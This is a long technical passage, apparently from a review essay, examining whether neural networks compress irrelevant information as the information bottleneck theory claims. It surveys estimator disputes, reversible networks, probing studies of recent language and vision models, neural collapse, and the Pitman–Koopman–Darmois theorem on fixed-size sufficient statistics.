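Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in 2017, while the critique was under public review for the ICLR conference. In a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", they accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators, one that treats every activation vector as the centre of a small cloud of noise and another that uses the distances between neighbouring vectors. They still found no compression with ReLU. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

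Later studies found compression in some ReLU networks. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Noshad and colleagues (2019) applied a new estimator to the ReLU example from the reply and saw both phases. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) let the bins adapt to the activations and found compression in some ReLU networks. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports that Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that compression can occur with ReLU when the task contains both relevant and irrelevant information. This agrees with Saxe and colleagues' own result for irrelevant inputs.

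These findings rule out the simple version of the critique, that only neurons that saturate at both ends can compress, but they don't restore the general claim. Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Bernhard Geiger, list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the negative studies, which examined infinitely wide networks, where the information is easier to compute. Recent work on the original task also found that compression depends on the activation function. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested five functions, and the standard measure showed compression only for tanh.

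Better estimators could not settle the dispute, because the result also depends on the noise or bin width that researchers assume. Suppose one linear network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1, while another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. Both compute the same function, so they generalise identically. If the input is normally distributed with variance 1 and we assume noise of variance 1 in the hidden layer, the first network's hidden layer holds 0.5 bits of information about the input and the second's holds 3.3 bits. These figures are exact, and they differ because of the assumed noise, which neither network contains.

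### When the true value is constant or infinite

Ordinary networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. According to Westphal and colleagues' summary, Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) showed that I(X; Z) in such networks is in theory either infinite or constant, so it cannot fall during training.

I(X; Z) is infinite when the inputs vary continuously, because the input then determines the activations to unlimited precision. Amjad and Geiger (2019) proved this for deterministic networks with any of the standard activation functions. With a finite list of inputs, I(X; Z) stays constant if the activation functions are invertible and the initial weights are random. Two different inputs then almost never give the same activations, so the input can be recovered exactly from the representation, and I(X; Z) equals the logarithm of the number of inputs.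 For the 4,096 patterns, it is 12 bits before, during and after training.

Amjad and Geiger also concluded that it is hard to train a deterministic network directly on the bottleneck objective. The objective is either infinite, which leaves nothing to minimise, or finite but constant over whole regions of weights, so small changes to the weights don't show which way to move.

The falling curves tracked the clustering of the networks' representations. Goldfeld and colleagues studied networks with actual noise in their hidden layers, for which I(X; Z) is finite and can change. These networks compressed when the representations of different inputs moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. Binned estimates in deterministic networks also fall as representations cluster, because inputs with nearby activations share bins. In the one-neuron example, the outputs for 1 and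 3 were 0.44 apart at w = 0.5 and only 0.04 apart at w = 2. Clustering is a real change in the network, and it can be useful if the inputs that move together have the same label. But it is a change in distances, and invertible transformations can change distances without changing mutual information.

### Labels without noise

Another difficulty is that in most classification data sets, each input has exactly one correct label. *Caveats for information bottleneck* (2018) identifies three problems that arise when the input determines the label.

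A summary can never contain more information about the label than about the input, nor more than the label's entropy, H(Y). When the input determines the label, some summary reaches the lower of these limits at every value of I(X; Z), so the bottleneck curve rises in a straight line to H(Y) and then stays flat. A summary can lie on the rising part without any gradual selection of features. For example, a summary that gives the correct label with probability one half and is otherwise blank has I(X; Z) and I(Z; Y) both equal to half of H(Y), which puts it on the curve. Varying β does not trace the curve, because the best summary is empty for β below 1 and contains all the information about the label for β above 1, while at exactly 1 every point on the rising part is equally good.

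The third problem undermines the claim that layers trade information about the label for a shorter summary of the input. If a network makes few errors, its last layer holds nearly all of H(Y), and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer. The layers can therefore differ in how much they keep about the input, but hardly in how much they keep about the label. *Caveats for information bottleneck* demonstrates all three problems on MNIST and shows that they also arise approximately when the labels contain a little noise. The 2017 experiment was close to this case, since its input held about 0.99 of a possible 1 bit about the label.

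Noiseless labels also limit how much full compression could help people and networks share concepts, because the minimal sufficient statistic for such a label is the label itself. A network that reached it would keep only the name of the animal in a photograph, so a person with the same summary would share with the network only the grouping that the labels already gave.

### Exact measurements

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate mutual information by training quantised networks, in which each neuron's output can take only a limited number of values, here 256. The rounding is part of the network, since each layer receives only the rounded values from the one before. The mutual information is therefore finite, and one can compute it by counting, without assumptions about noise.

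They repeated the 2017 task with 50 networks of each type. Every network showed both phases in its output layer. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the information in the earlier layers hardly changed. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed. The critics were therefore right that the original finding depends on the activation function, but binning alone does not explain it.

At the usual 32-bit precision, almost no information disappeared between layers. Networks whose neurons could take only 16 values lost more, and their plots looked much like the original binned ones, but they also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues take this as a sign that coarse binning leaves out information that a network needs.

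On MNIST, they passed the images through ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Small compression phases appeared, but accuracy reached only about 90 per cent. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95 per cent, even though all their layers except the last kept the maximum possible information about the input throughout training.

### Generalising without losing information

Those networks preserved their inputs because they had room to. Reversible networks preserve them by design. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built one, which they called i-RevNet, for recognising objects in photographs. Each step splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and replaces them with

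a′ = b, b′ = a + F(b),

where F is an ordinary trainable block of layers. To undo the step, one sets b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(a′). This works for any F, including one that destroys information, because b itself always survives. Where a normal image network would shrink the picture, i-RevNet rearranges the pixels without dropping any. The network loses information only in its final stage, which turns the last representation into scores for the classes.

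On ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, i-RevNet performed about as well as comparable standard networks. One can recover the photograph from any of its representations before the final stage, so its hidden layers are sufficient for the label but very far from minimal. The network still generalises, which refutes the claim that hidden layers must lose information for it to do so. Every classifier discards information when it outputs a label, but this happens because a label holds less information than the input, and it isn't evidence of how the network organises that input.

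Jacobsen and colleagues also found that representations of images from the same class drew closer together with depth, and that the classes became easier to separate with a linear boundary. The clustering that produces apparent compression in other networks therefore also occurs in one that provably loses no information about its input.

A weaker connection between compression and generalisation does survive. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves a limit on the gap between a network's loss on its n training examples and its expected loss. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

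√((I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S) + 1) / n).

Here I(X; Z | Y) is the information the representation holds about the input beyond what the label provides, φ is the part of the network that computes the representation, and S is the training set. Irrelevant information now appears under a square root, whereas in the 2015 argument each extra bit doubled the limit.

The second term, I(φ; S), covers the case where an encoder memorises the training labels and gives every input a very short code. I(X; Z | Y) would then be small even though the network did badly on new examples. According to *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, controlling the information about the input is one way to obtain good performance, but not a necessary one. i-RevNet, for example, generalises well even though its first term is as large as it can be and the limit therefore gives no useful guarantee.

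### What mutual information cannot show

By 2023 the measurements could be reconciled easily. Binned and noise-based estimates measure how tightly a network clusters its representations at a scale the experimenter chooses. This clustering often increases during training, depending on the activation function, the task and the layer. Tests contradicted both the random-walk explanation and the claim that generalisation requires compression.

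Shannon information cannot determine whether this clustering produces a better summary because, as with the letter code for the coin, it ignores how a representation encodes information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby themselves pointed out a version of this problem. Randomly shuffling the input patterns leaves their mutual information with a deterministic label unchanged, even though a simple rule may become very complicated. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* criticises the standard theory for ignoring the head that must use the representation, and proposes measuring only the information that a given kind of head, such as a linear one, can use.

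Taken literally, the second premise is false for many successful networks, whose hidden layers can retain the entire input. It may still hold in a weaker sense if training makes irrelevant information hard to extract or easy to destroy with a small amount of noise. Testing this weaker version requires specifying the noise or the method of extracting the information in advance, and two networks that count as nearly minimal under one choice may differ widely under another.

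## How much irrelevant information recent networks keep

Some successful networks keep everything about their inputs, so training does not always remove irrelevant information. These cases do not show how much of it the large networks now in use remove. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models, image classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures, and most found that the models kept far more information than their tasks required. One study placed large language models close to a theoretical limit on compression, but its argument relies on an inequality that does not necessarily apply to the quantities it measured.

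### A test that a copy fails

A copy of the input is always sufficient, so a network that just copies its input will get a perfect score on any test that only decodes the right answer from a representation. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) call such a network a copycat and compare trained networks with it in a separate test of minimality.

Orhan and Ma claimed in 2017 that ordinary networks trained to make good estimates learn to represent whole probability distributions. Later work re-examined their evidence, which came from cue combination, the task of estimating one quantity from several noisy signals, as when a person judges an object's size by sight and touch. A network first learns to combine two cues. The experimenter then freezes its hidden layer and connects it to a larger network that also receives a third cue. To weigh the third cue correctly,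 the larger network needs information about how reliable the first two were, so success seems to show that the hidden layer represents uncertainty. Trained networks passed this test, but a network whose hidden layer just copies its input also passes.

In Kalburge and Lengyel's version, each cue is the activity of 50 simulated neurons. Each neuron fires at random, and more often when the stimulus z is close to its preferred value. A gain that changes from trial to trial multiplies the firing rates within each group, and a higher gain makes the cue more reliable. The network sees 100 spike counts, x₁ to x₁₀₀. If all stimuli are equally likely beforehand, the preferred values sᵢ are evenly spaced and the response curves are bell curves of equal width σ, then the probability of z given the counts is proportional to

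exp(−Σ xᵢ (z − sᵢ)² / 2σ²).

The counts affect this curve only through the total number of spikes, Σxᵢ, and the sum of the preferred values of the neurons that fired them, counted once per spike, Σxᵢsᵢ. These two numbers are a minimal sufficient statistic for the stimulus, so a network could discard almost all the detail in the 100 counts.

Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks with 200 hidden neurons on this task, then trained further networks, called probes, to read the hidden activations. They trained one probe to recover the probability distribution over z and another to recover the 100 counts. If the representation is minimal, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. The first did reasonably well, but the second recovered the counts about as well as it did from a copycat. The same happened on a harder task that required adding two separate stimuli.

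Networks trained on only the two lowest gains discarded input information late in training and ended up keeping the best estimate but not its uncertainty. This is some evidence for compression towards the minimum, because the networks learned from squared error, for which the best estimate alone is sufficient. Kalburge and Lengyel instead count the result as a failure to represent the distribution.

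They also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track a moving quantity from 40 noisy observations. The best method, the Kalman filter, keeps a running estimate and can forget the individual observations. The trained networks forgot older observations much less thoroughly than the filter. When the hidden layer was reduced from 13 neurons to 5, it could no longer hold a copy of the recent observations, which should have forced the networks to summarise them. The smaller networks still performed well, but encoded uncertainty no better than the copycat.

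A network could also keep surplus information in a separate part of the activation space, leaving the distribution easy to read. Kalburge and Lengyel tested this with linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations. In the addition task, nonlinear probes outperformed linear ones by about as much after training as before, so training had not made the distribution noticeably easier to read. The networks were small and the tasks were artificial, chosen because the correct distribution is known exactly. The results therefore refute a general tendency towards minimal summaries, but they don't show how large networks behave.

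### Language models near a compression limit

The strongest evidence for compression in large networks comes from Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*. They conclude that training gives language models a nearly optimal compression of text for predicting what comes next. Most of their evidence on training comes from three OLMo2 models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training.

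Measuring information by dividing every neuron's range into bins takes too much memory at this scale. Conklin and colleagues instead keep only the direction of each activation vector. They scatter 100 reference points at random over the sphere of possible directions and split each vector's weight among the points, giving nearer points more. Averaging over all the vectors in a sample of text gives a distribution over the 100 points, and its entropy stands for H(Z). Averaging only over the vectors that share an input x gives H(Z | x). The information is then

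I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σ p(x) H(Z | x),

which they divide by the largest possible entropy and average over all layers.

The true input is the whole preceding text, here up to 512 tokens, but most long contexts occur only once in a sample. Conklin and colleagues therefore shorten X to the last one, two, three or four tokens, including the current one, and shorten the following text Y to the same length. The model still computes the representation Z from the full context. They call I(X; Z) complexity and I(Y; Z) expressivity. They measure optimality as the ratio of expressivity to complexity, and treat 1 as the limit.

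On 10,000 passages of web text, the 7-billion-parameter model went through two phases like those in the 2017 experiment. Complexity and expressivity first rose together. As the loss levelled off, complexity for single tokens fell while expressivity held steady, and the ratio moved towards 1. For three or four tokens, both quantities fell. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The smallest model completed only the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the limit.

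Conklin and colleagues suggest that compressing such complex data takes a minimum number of parameters. Evidence from two other model families is mixed. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, behaved like the smallest OLMo2 model. But the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding at the end of training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to undertraining, since the Pythia models were trained on only about 7 per cent as much text as the OLMo2 models.

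They also compared these measures with average scores on six benchmarks, using 47 finished models from six families. At the single-token level, the rank correlation with performance was −0.38 for complexity, 0.08 for expressivity and 0.52 for the ratio of expressivity to complexity. Models that kept less information about the current token, relative to what they kept about the next one, tended to perform better. The relationship is moderate, and the 47 models are not independent cases, because models in one family share data and training methods. The ratio did not predict scores on a benchmark for following precise instructions, where the correlation was 0.07. The amount of information models kept about which of two replies people preferred had a correlation of 0.76 with average performance.

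### Why a copy can lie on the limit

Conklin and colleagues' limit is the line where I(Y; Z) equals I(X; Z). They note that this limit is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. They could not compute the curve because their numerical method stopped converging for vocabularies larger than 50,000 tokens, so they assume it follows the line until it levels off. That assumption is correct when the input determines the target, but a few tokens of text rarely determine the next ones.

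If the limit is too high, a model close to it must be even closer to the true limit, so this alone would not undermine the result. But noisy data should keep models well below the limit. In Nikolaou's task with noisy labels, the most likely label contains one bit of information about the input and 0.39 bits about the actual label, a ratio of only 0.39, even though no other division of the inputs into two groups gives more information about the actual label. Ratios close to 1 in natural text are therefore a reason to check whether the limit applies at all.

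The line comes from the data processing inequality. If Z depends on the future Y only through X, then I(Y; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Z). This condition holds when X is the whole context, but it can fail when X is only the last few tokens, because Z may also carry information about Y from earlier tokens.

Suppose the context X consists of two independent fair bits, and the next token always repeats the earlier one. If X is shortened to one token, only the current bit remains, and it gives no information about the next token.

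| What Z keeps | Information about the whole context | Measured complexity | Measured expressivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Earlier bit only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | unlimited |
| Current bit only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |

The copycat, which discards nothing, lies exactly on the supposed limit, and the minimal sufficient statistic, the earlier bit, lies above it. A ratio of 1 therefore does not show that a model has discarded irrelevant information about its context. In Conklin and colleagues' data, some estimates with four tokens cross the limit. They attribute this to noise from sparse data, but shortening the context could also cause it.

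Sparse data can also make complexity and expressivity look equal. If every sequence of n tokens occurred only once in the sample, each H(Z | x) and each H(Z | y) would describe a single activation vector. Their averages would be equal, so complexity and expressivity would be equal for any network, even an untrained one. Many short sequences recur in real text, so this effect is only partial, but it gets stronger as n increases. Conklin and colleagues found models closer to the line when they used more tokens, which they interpret as pressure to represent tokens in context. Sparsity alone does not explain why the ratio changes during training when n stays fixed.

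Even a point on the true bottleneck curve need not be sufficient, because the minimal sufficient statistic lies only where the curve levels off. Conklin and colleagues put this point at 0.7 of the maximum possible information for the largest vocabulary they could handle. The highest single-token complexity they measured in any model was 0.15. If the two scales are comparable, as the researchers assume, and the limit holds, the representations contain at most about a fifth of what the current token reveals about the next. A model that kept so little information would predict text worse than a table of word pairs, which language models easily outperform. The estimate must therefore miss most of what the activations encode. Conklin and colleagues offer their figures for comparing models, not as true entropies.

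Their results are better evidence of a change in how the activations are arranged. During training, the direction of an activation vector comes to depend less on the current token alone. In larger models, a greater share of the measured information is about context than in the smallest one. This could make useful information easier to read without removing the rest.

### Surplus information just before the answer

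If networks discarded irrelevant information as they processed an input, little of it should remain when they are about to answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?*, using three models that take both images and text. They showed each model scenes of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the scene contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the scene from the hidden activations and from the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token.

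The table shows how accurately the probes recovered attributes of the object in question from one of these models, LLaVA-7B.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Best hidden layer | 81% | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Two highest logits | 14% | 34% | 52% | 55% |
| Highest logits, two per layer of the network | 79% | 96% | 71% | 77% |

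The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", contained almost no information about these attributes. But with a few dozen more logits, the probes could recover most of what they found in the hidden layers. This included attributes the question had not mentioned, such as the size and material of the blue sphere, although the probes recovered mentioned attributes more accurately.

The hidden layers also held information about other objects. In LLaVA-7B, probes recovered these objects' colours, shapes, materials and sizes with 57 to 87 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. On ordinary photographs, probes of all three models' hidden layers detected whether a person was present with 93 or 94 per cent accuracy when the question concerned something else. Accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, when the probes used the two highest logits, and was between 73 and 84 per cent when they used two logits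 per layer.

Whether this information is irrelevant depends on the target. Answering the question requires only the probability of "yes". But these models learned to predict many kinds of text about images, and a later sentence might mention the sphere's size or the person in the background. Fedzechkina and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model has to support targets that nobody specified in advance, so it is unclear what its representation should be minimal for.

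The logits are a clearer case than the hidden layers because, in a transformer (the standard design for language models), the final layer's output at one position affects later text only through the token chosen there. The model therefore cannot be storing information in it for later use. But some of the extra information may still belong in a minimal summary, because log loss rewards the right probability for every token in the vocabulary. If people occasionally answer such a question with "metal" instead of "yes", the best probabilities depend slightly on the sphere's material, and a minimal sufficient statistic would have to preserve that dependence, however little it affects the loss. A network could therefore be exactly minimal for the next token and still keep a good deal of information about a scene.

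### Image networks compared with random weights

A network may lose information because its layers are narrow, so a fair test of the second premise has to separate the effect of training from the effect of the network's design. Spiridonov and colleagues separated the two effects in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they took the small patch of activations that its filters take as input and measured how much of the patch's variance a linear decoder could recover from the layer's output. They then replaced that layer's weights with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same patches.

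Recoverability generally fell with depth. In seven of the nine networks, it fell from about 100 per cent in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last, excluding layers whose filters read only a single position. But it fell nearly as much when the weights were random. Across 13 models, including four trained on smaller data sets, the average difference between trained and random weights ranged from −10.3 to +3.9 percentage points. It was negative in ten models, meaning that training had reduced recoverability. In ResNet50, a widely used network, the difference was only −0.3 points. Spiridonov and colleagues consider differences below about one point too small to trust, because they could depend on the choice of decoder.

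The best predictor of recoverability was how much a layer had to compress its input, measured as the number of independent directions that hold 98 per cent of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 have identical dimensions, yet their recoverability was 52, 85, 52 and 38 per cent. The layer with 85 per cent had 3.5 directions per output channel, while the others had between 6.8 and 7.6.

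Training has a small net effect on recoverability because its larger effects partly cancel. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random weights. Copying the directions that the trained layer responds to usually raised recoverability, but copying how strongly it responds to each direction, or how often its neurons are active, lowered it in all 13 models. Training thus aligned layers with their inputs and made them more selective.

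These figures show that an ordinary decline in recoverable information with depth is weak evidence that training has removed anything. They do not show how much of the original photograph survives, because each measurement starts again from the layer's own input. They also do not separate relevant from irrelevant information, so a layer that dropped the background and kept the animal could have the same score as one that did the reverse.

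### Pressures for and against compression

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, explain why noise should favour minimal summaries. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects the input but is independent of the target, such as the lighting in a photograph of an animal. For any sufficient representation, they prove that

I(Z; N) ≤ I(Z; X) − I(X; Y).

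The proof starts from the fact that Z can contain no more information about the nuisance and target together than about the input. Because the nuisance and target are independent, the amounts Z contains about each sum to no more than the amount it contains about both together. A sufficient Z contains I(X; Y) about the target, so at most the rest of its information about the input can be about the nuisance. For example, if a representation keeps 50 bits about a photograph and the label accounts for 10, it contains at most 40 bits about any nuisance. When the input determines the label, some nuisance reaches that limit, so only a minimal representation is free of all nuisances.

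Noise between layers limits how much information can pass through. Dropout, for instance, adds such noise by turning off randomly chosen neurons during training. If the network remains sufficient despite the noise, it must use more of its limited capacity for information about the target. Achille and Soatto also prove that the information the weights hold about the training set bounds the information in the activations, and that adding noise to the weights can limit the information they hold. In Achille and Soatto's experiments, the information a network needed in its weights grew with every additional example when it memorised random labels, but levelled off when the labels were real.

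These results apply when noise limits the information and the network still succeeds. But most networks run without noise after training, and can then transmit details that noise obscured during training.

Weight decay, another common training method, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a weight does not affect the answer, the loss does not counteract this shrinkage. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, such a weight falls to 0.7 per cent of its original size after 100,000 steps. Weight decay alone does not remove an irrelevant feature from a noiseless layer, because multiplying by a large number restores it. Combined with noise, however, it can remove almost all of the layer's information about the feature. For example, if the feature is normally distributed with variance 1, its weight starts at 1, and the layer adds noise with standard deviation 0.1, the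 layer initially has 3.3 bits of information about the feature. The same decay reduces this to 0.003 bits.

Continuing to train a classifier long after it has fitted its training labels can produce a more visible kind of compression, called neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents it in the last layer before the output. The activations for training examples of the same class move towards their average, and the class averages move as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). The averages of three classes, for example, form an equilateral triangle.

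If the collapse were complete, the last layer would keep only the class of each training image, which is the minimal sufficient statistic when each image has one correct label. Neural collapse is therefore the best evidence that ordinary training can approach a minimal summary, but it concerns only one layer. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) states that its definitions use class averages computed from the training data, so activations for new images may vary more. If some training labels are wrong and the network memorises them, the activations collapse to the recorded labels instead of the true label probabilities.

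Language models do not meet the usual conditions for the full pattern. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains that the pattern requires training to continue after the error reaches zero, and at most one more class than the representation has dimensions. A language model treats each token in its vocabulary as a class, and there are often far more tokens than dimensions. It also cannot reach zero error on natural text, because the same words can have several continuations.

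Residual connections work against compression. They are standard in transformers and many image networks, and they add a layer's result to its input instead of replacing it:

z′ = z + F(z).

If F does nothing, all the information passes through unchanged. To erase a feature, F has to learn to cancel it. A block cannot erase anything if its F always brings different inputs closer together. If two different inputs z and w gave the same output, then z − w would equal F(w) − F(z), so F would have kept them the same distance apart, which contradicts the assumption. The block is therefore invertible, even if F alone is not.

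Residual connections also complicate the theory of successive compression, because information can bypass individual layers. Achille and Soatto point out that their results still apply if one treats each block, including its bypass, as a single step.

Designers can push a network towards a minimal representation by adding penalties during training. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the input by an adjustable matrix before passing it to the rest of the network. One penalty pushes whole rows of the matrix to zero, which removes dimensions of the representation, and another does the same to columns, which removes input variables. If no relevant effect is too weak and their other assumptions hold, the method finds the smallest sufficient number of dimensions with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount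 of data grows. This result depends on the penalties, which ordinary training lacks. The method also minimises the number of dimensions, whereas a minimal sufficient statistic minimises information.

### Measures that make minimality testable

Several researchers have changed the definition of minimality because ordinary mutual information is infinite or constant in most deterministic networks. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* defines minimality relative to what a given class of networks can compute. A representation is minimal achievable if no network in the class can irreversibly reduce it further while keeping it sufficient. It may still contain surplus information if removing that information would require a function outside the class.

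The same paper replaces mutual information with a quantity that stays finite for continuous inputs:

C(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) − E[log J(X)].

Here H is the version of entropy for continuous variables, and J measures how much f locally stretches or shrinks the input. Subtracting log J removes the effect of scale, so C falls if f is irreversible and otherwise stays the same. For example, if f multiplies a number by 10, its entropy and the average of log J both rise by log 10, and C does not change. If f discards the sign of a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, C falls by exactly one bit.

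Training a network to reduce C did not clearly improve its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 20-layer network trained on 40,000 images reached 81.7 per cent accuracy with ordinary training and 81.6 per cent with a weak penalty on C. A penalty a hundred times stronger reduced accuracy to 75.8 per cent. These results fit the finding that generalisation does not require compression.

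Westphal and colleagues changed the complexity term differently. Their measure averages the information about the network's output that comes from each input feature alone and from all the other features together. It therefore favours synergy, which is information that appears only when features are combined. With this measure, they found compression phases for all five activation functions they tested on the 2017 task and in image networks with up to 110 layers.

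But a lower value does not necessarily mean that a network has discarded more information. For example, if the input is two fair bits, an output that is 1 exactly when the bits differ has a complexity of zero, because neither bit alone provides any information about it. An output that copies the first bit has a complexity of half a bit, yet both outputs contain exactly one bit of information about the input. The measure also considers only the output, so a network could store its entire input in its hidden layers without affecting the score.

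Measuring decoder-relative information comes closer to testing the weaker form of the second premise. This is how much a representation lowers the best loss that a chosen class of decoders, such as linear ones, can achieve. Unlike Shannon information, it can increase when the representation is processed. By this standard, a representation is close to minimal if the decoders can recover the target from it but little else.

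This standard depends on the decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues tried wider decoders in 60 cases, and in 37 per cent of them, widening the decoder from 4 to 16 times the layer's width changed the share of variance recovered by at least one percentage point. A larger decoder may recover information that a smaller one does not. The standard also undermines the third premise, that minimal statistics are unique. Scrambling a representation can make information unavailable to a linear decoder without destroying it, so two networks may both pass as nearly minimal even if one still contains surplus information in scrambled form and the other has discarded it.

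## Which data have a sufficient statistic of fixed size

Even a network that discarded all irrelevant information would have to fit the rest into layers with a fixed number of neurons. The size of an exact summary depends on the distribution that generated the data. The number of heads summarises ten coin flips or ten million, but for some distributions the smallest sufficient statistic grows with every observation. By the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, under certain conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic with a fixed number of components. This limit is much weaker if the summary may lose even a small fraction of a bit.

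### The theorem and its conditions

An exponential family is a set of distributions whose densities have the form

p(x; θ) = C(θ) · h(x) · exp(f₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + f_k(θ)g_k(x)).

Here C(θ) makes the total probability equal 1, h does not involve θ, and the smallest possible k is the order of the family. When observations are independent, their densities multiply, so their exponents add. By the factorisation theorem, the k sums Σg₁(xᵢ), …, Σg_k(xᵢ) are sufficient for samples of any size. An analyst can update these sums with each new observation and then discard the observation.

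The theorem is the converse. Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, finds it already implicit in a paper that Fisher published in 1934. Georges Darmois stated it a year later in a two-page report without a proof. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, gave a rigorous proof, and Edwin Pitman gave a more informal one in the same year. Pitman and Koopman assumed densities that are differentiable in both x and θ, as *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) points out. The modern version in Dudley (2013), *Exponential families*, needs no smoothness in θ. Its conditions are:

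- The observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.
- Every density in the family is continuous and positive throughout the same connected region, so the support (the set of possible observations) does not depend on θ.
- The densities have continuous, bounded first derivatives in x.
- The statistic consists of k numbers, where k is smaller than the sample size n, and it varies continuously with the sample. The factorisation holds for every sample, not just for almost every one.

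The family is then exponential, of order at most k. These conditions need to hold for only one sample size. If nine numbers can summarise ten observations without loss, then nine running totals can summarise a million. The smallest continuous exact summary therefore either stops growing or contains as many numbers as there are observations. It cannot grow slowly, for example in proportion to log n.

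### Why the proof leads to exponentials

The proof compares every θ with one reference value, θ₀. Let φ_θ(x) be the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation, log [p(x; θ) / p(x; θ₀)]. For the whole sample, the factor h cancels from the likelihood ratio, so the ratio depends on the data only through the statistic T. Because the observations are independent, its logarithm is a sum:

φ_θ(x₁) + … + φ_θ(xₙ) = F_θ(T(x₁, …, xₙ)).

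Each θ gives one such equation. The functions on the left may all differ, but every sum must be computable from the same k numbers.

Suppose that k + 1 of these functions were linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. If we fix all but k + 1 of the observations, the derivative of the jth sum with respect to the ith remaining observation is φ_j′(xᵢ). These derivatives form a square matrix, and linear independence guarantees that its determinant is nonzero for some sample. Near that sample, different observations always give different sums, so they must also give different values of T, since the sums are functions of T. This is impossible because no continuous function can map a region of k + 1 dimensions into k dimensions without giving some points the same value.

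So there are at most k independent functions of x, g₁ to g_k, and every log-likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, with weights that depend on θ. Undoing the logarithm gives the exponential form, with p(x; θ₀) as h. *Exponential families* (2003), an earlier version of Dudley's notes, contains the full proof, including the case where each observation is a vector.

### Normal, categorical, uniform and Cauchy samples

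| Distribution | Exact summary of n observations | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, unknown mean and spread | Sum and sum of squares | 2 |
| m categories, unknown probabilities | Count in each category | m − 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to θ | Largest observation | 1 |
| Cauchy, unknown centre | All observations, sorted by size | n |

The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic in x, so every log-likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of x, x² and a constant. The sum and the sum of squares of the observations are therefore sufficient.

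With m categories, the sample size and the first m − 1 counts determine the last count, so m − 1 counts are enough. Any family of distributions that gives all m categories positive probability is an exponential family, so data with finitely many possible values have a sufficient statistic of fixed size. This statistic can still be large. For independent draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 49,999 components.

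The smoothness conditions don't make sense when the possible values are infinite but countable, like the whole numbers. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, proved a counterpart for this case. If the family is not exponential and each of its distributions gives every value positive probability, there is an infinite set of samples in which every sufficient statistic takes different values for any two samples, unless they differ only in the order of their observations.

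The uniform distribution from 0 to θ is an exception to the theorem. The likelihood of a sample is 1/θⁿ if θ is at least as large as the largest observation, and zero otherwise. The largest observation is therefore sufficient, although the family is not exponential. The proof fails because the support depends on θ, so some likelihoods are zero and their logarithms are infinite. According to Führer, Pitman treated such cases in his 1936 paper. For example, if both ends of the interval depend on θ, the smallest and largest observations together are sufficient.

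The Cauchy distribution, with density 1 / (π(1 + (x − θ)²)), looks like a bell curve but has such heavy tails that it has no mean. The reciprocal of the likelihood of a sample is, up to a constant, the product of the factors 1 + (xⱼ − θ)². This is a polynomial in θ with roots xⱼ ± √−1, so the likelihood function determines the value of every observation. Since the likelihood function is minimal sufficient, the sorted sample is too, and only the order of the observations can be discarded.

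This is typical of non-exponential families. *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics* (Denny, 1969) cites a theorem by Eugene Dynkin that if the densities have continuous derivatives and the family is not exponential, every sufficient statistic is equivalent to the sorted sample. Denny showed that this can fail when the densities have corners.

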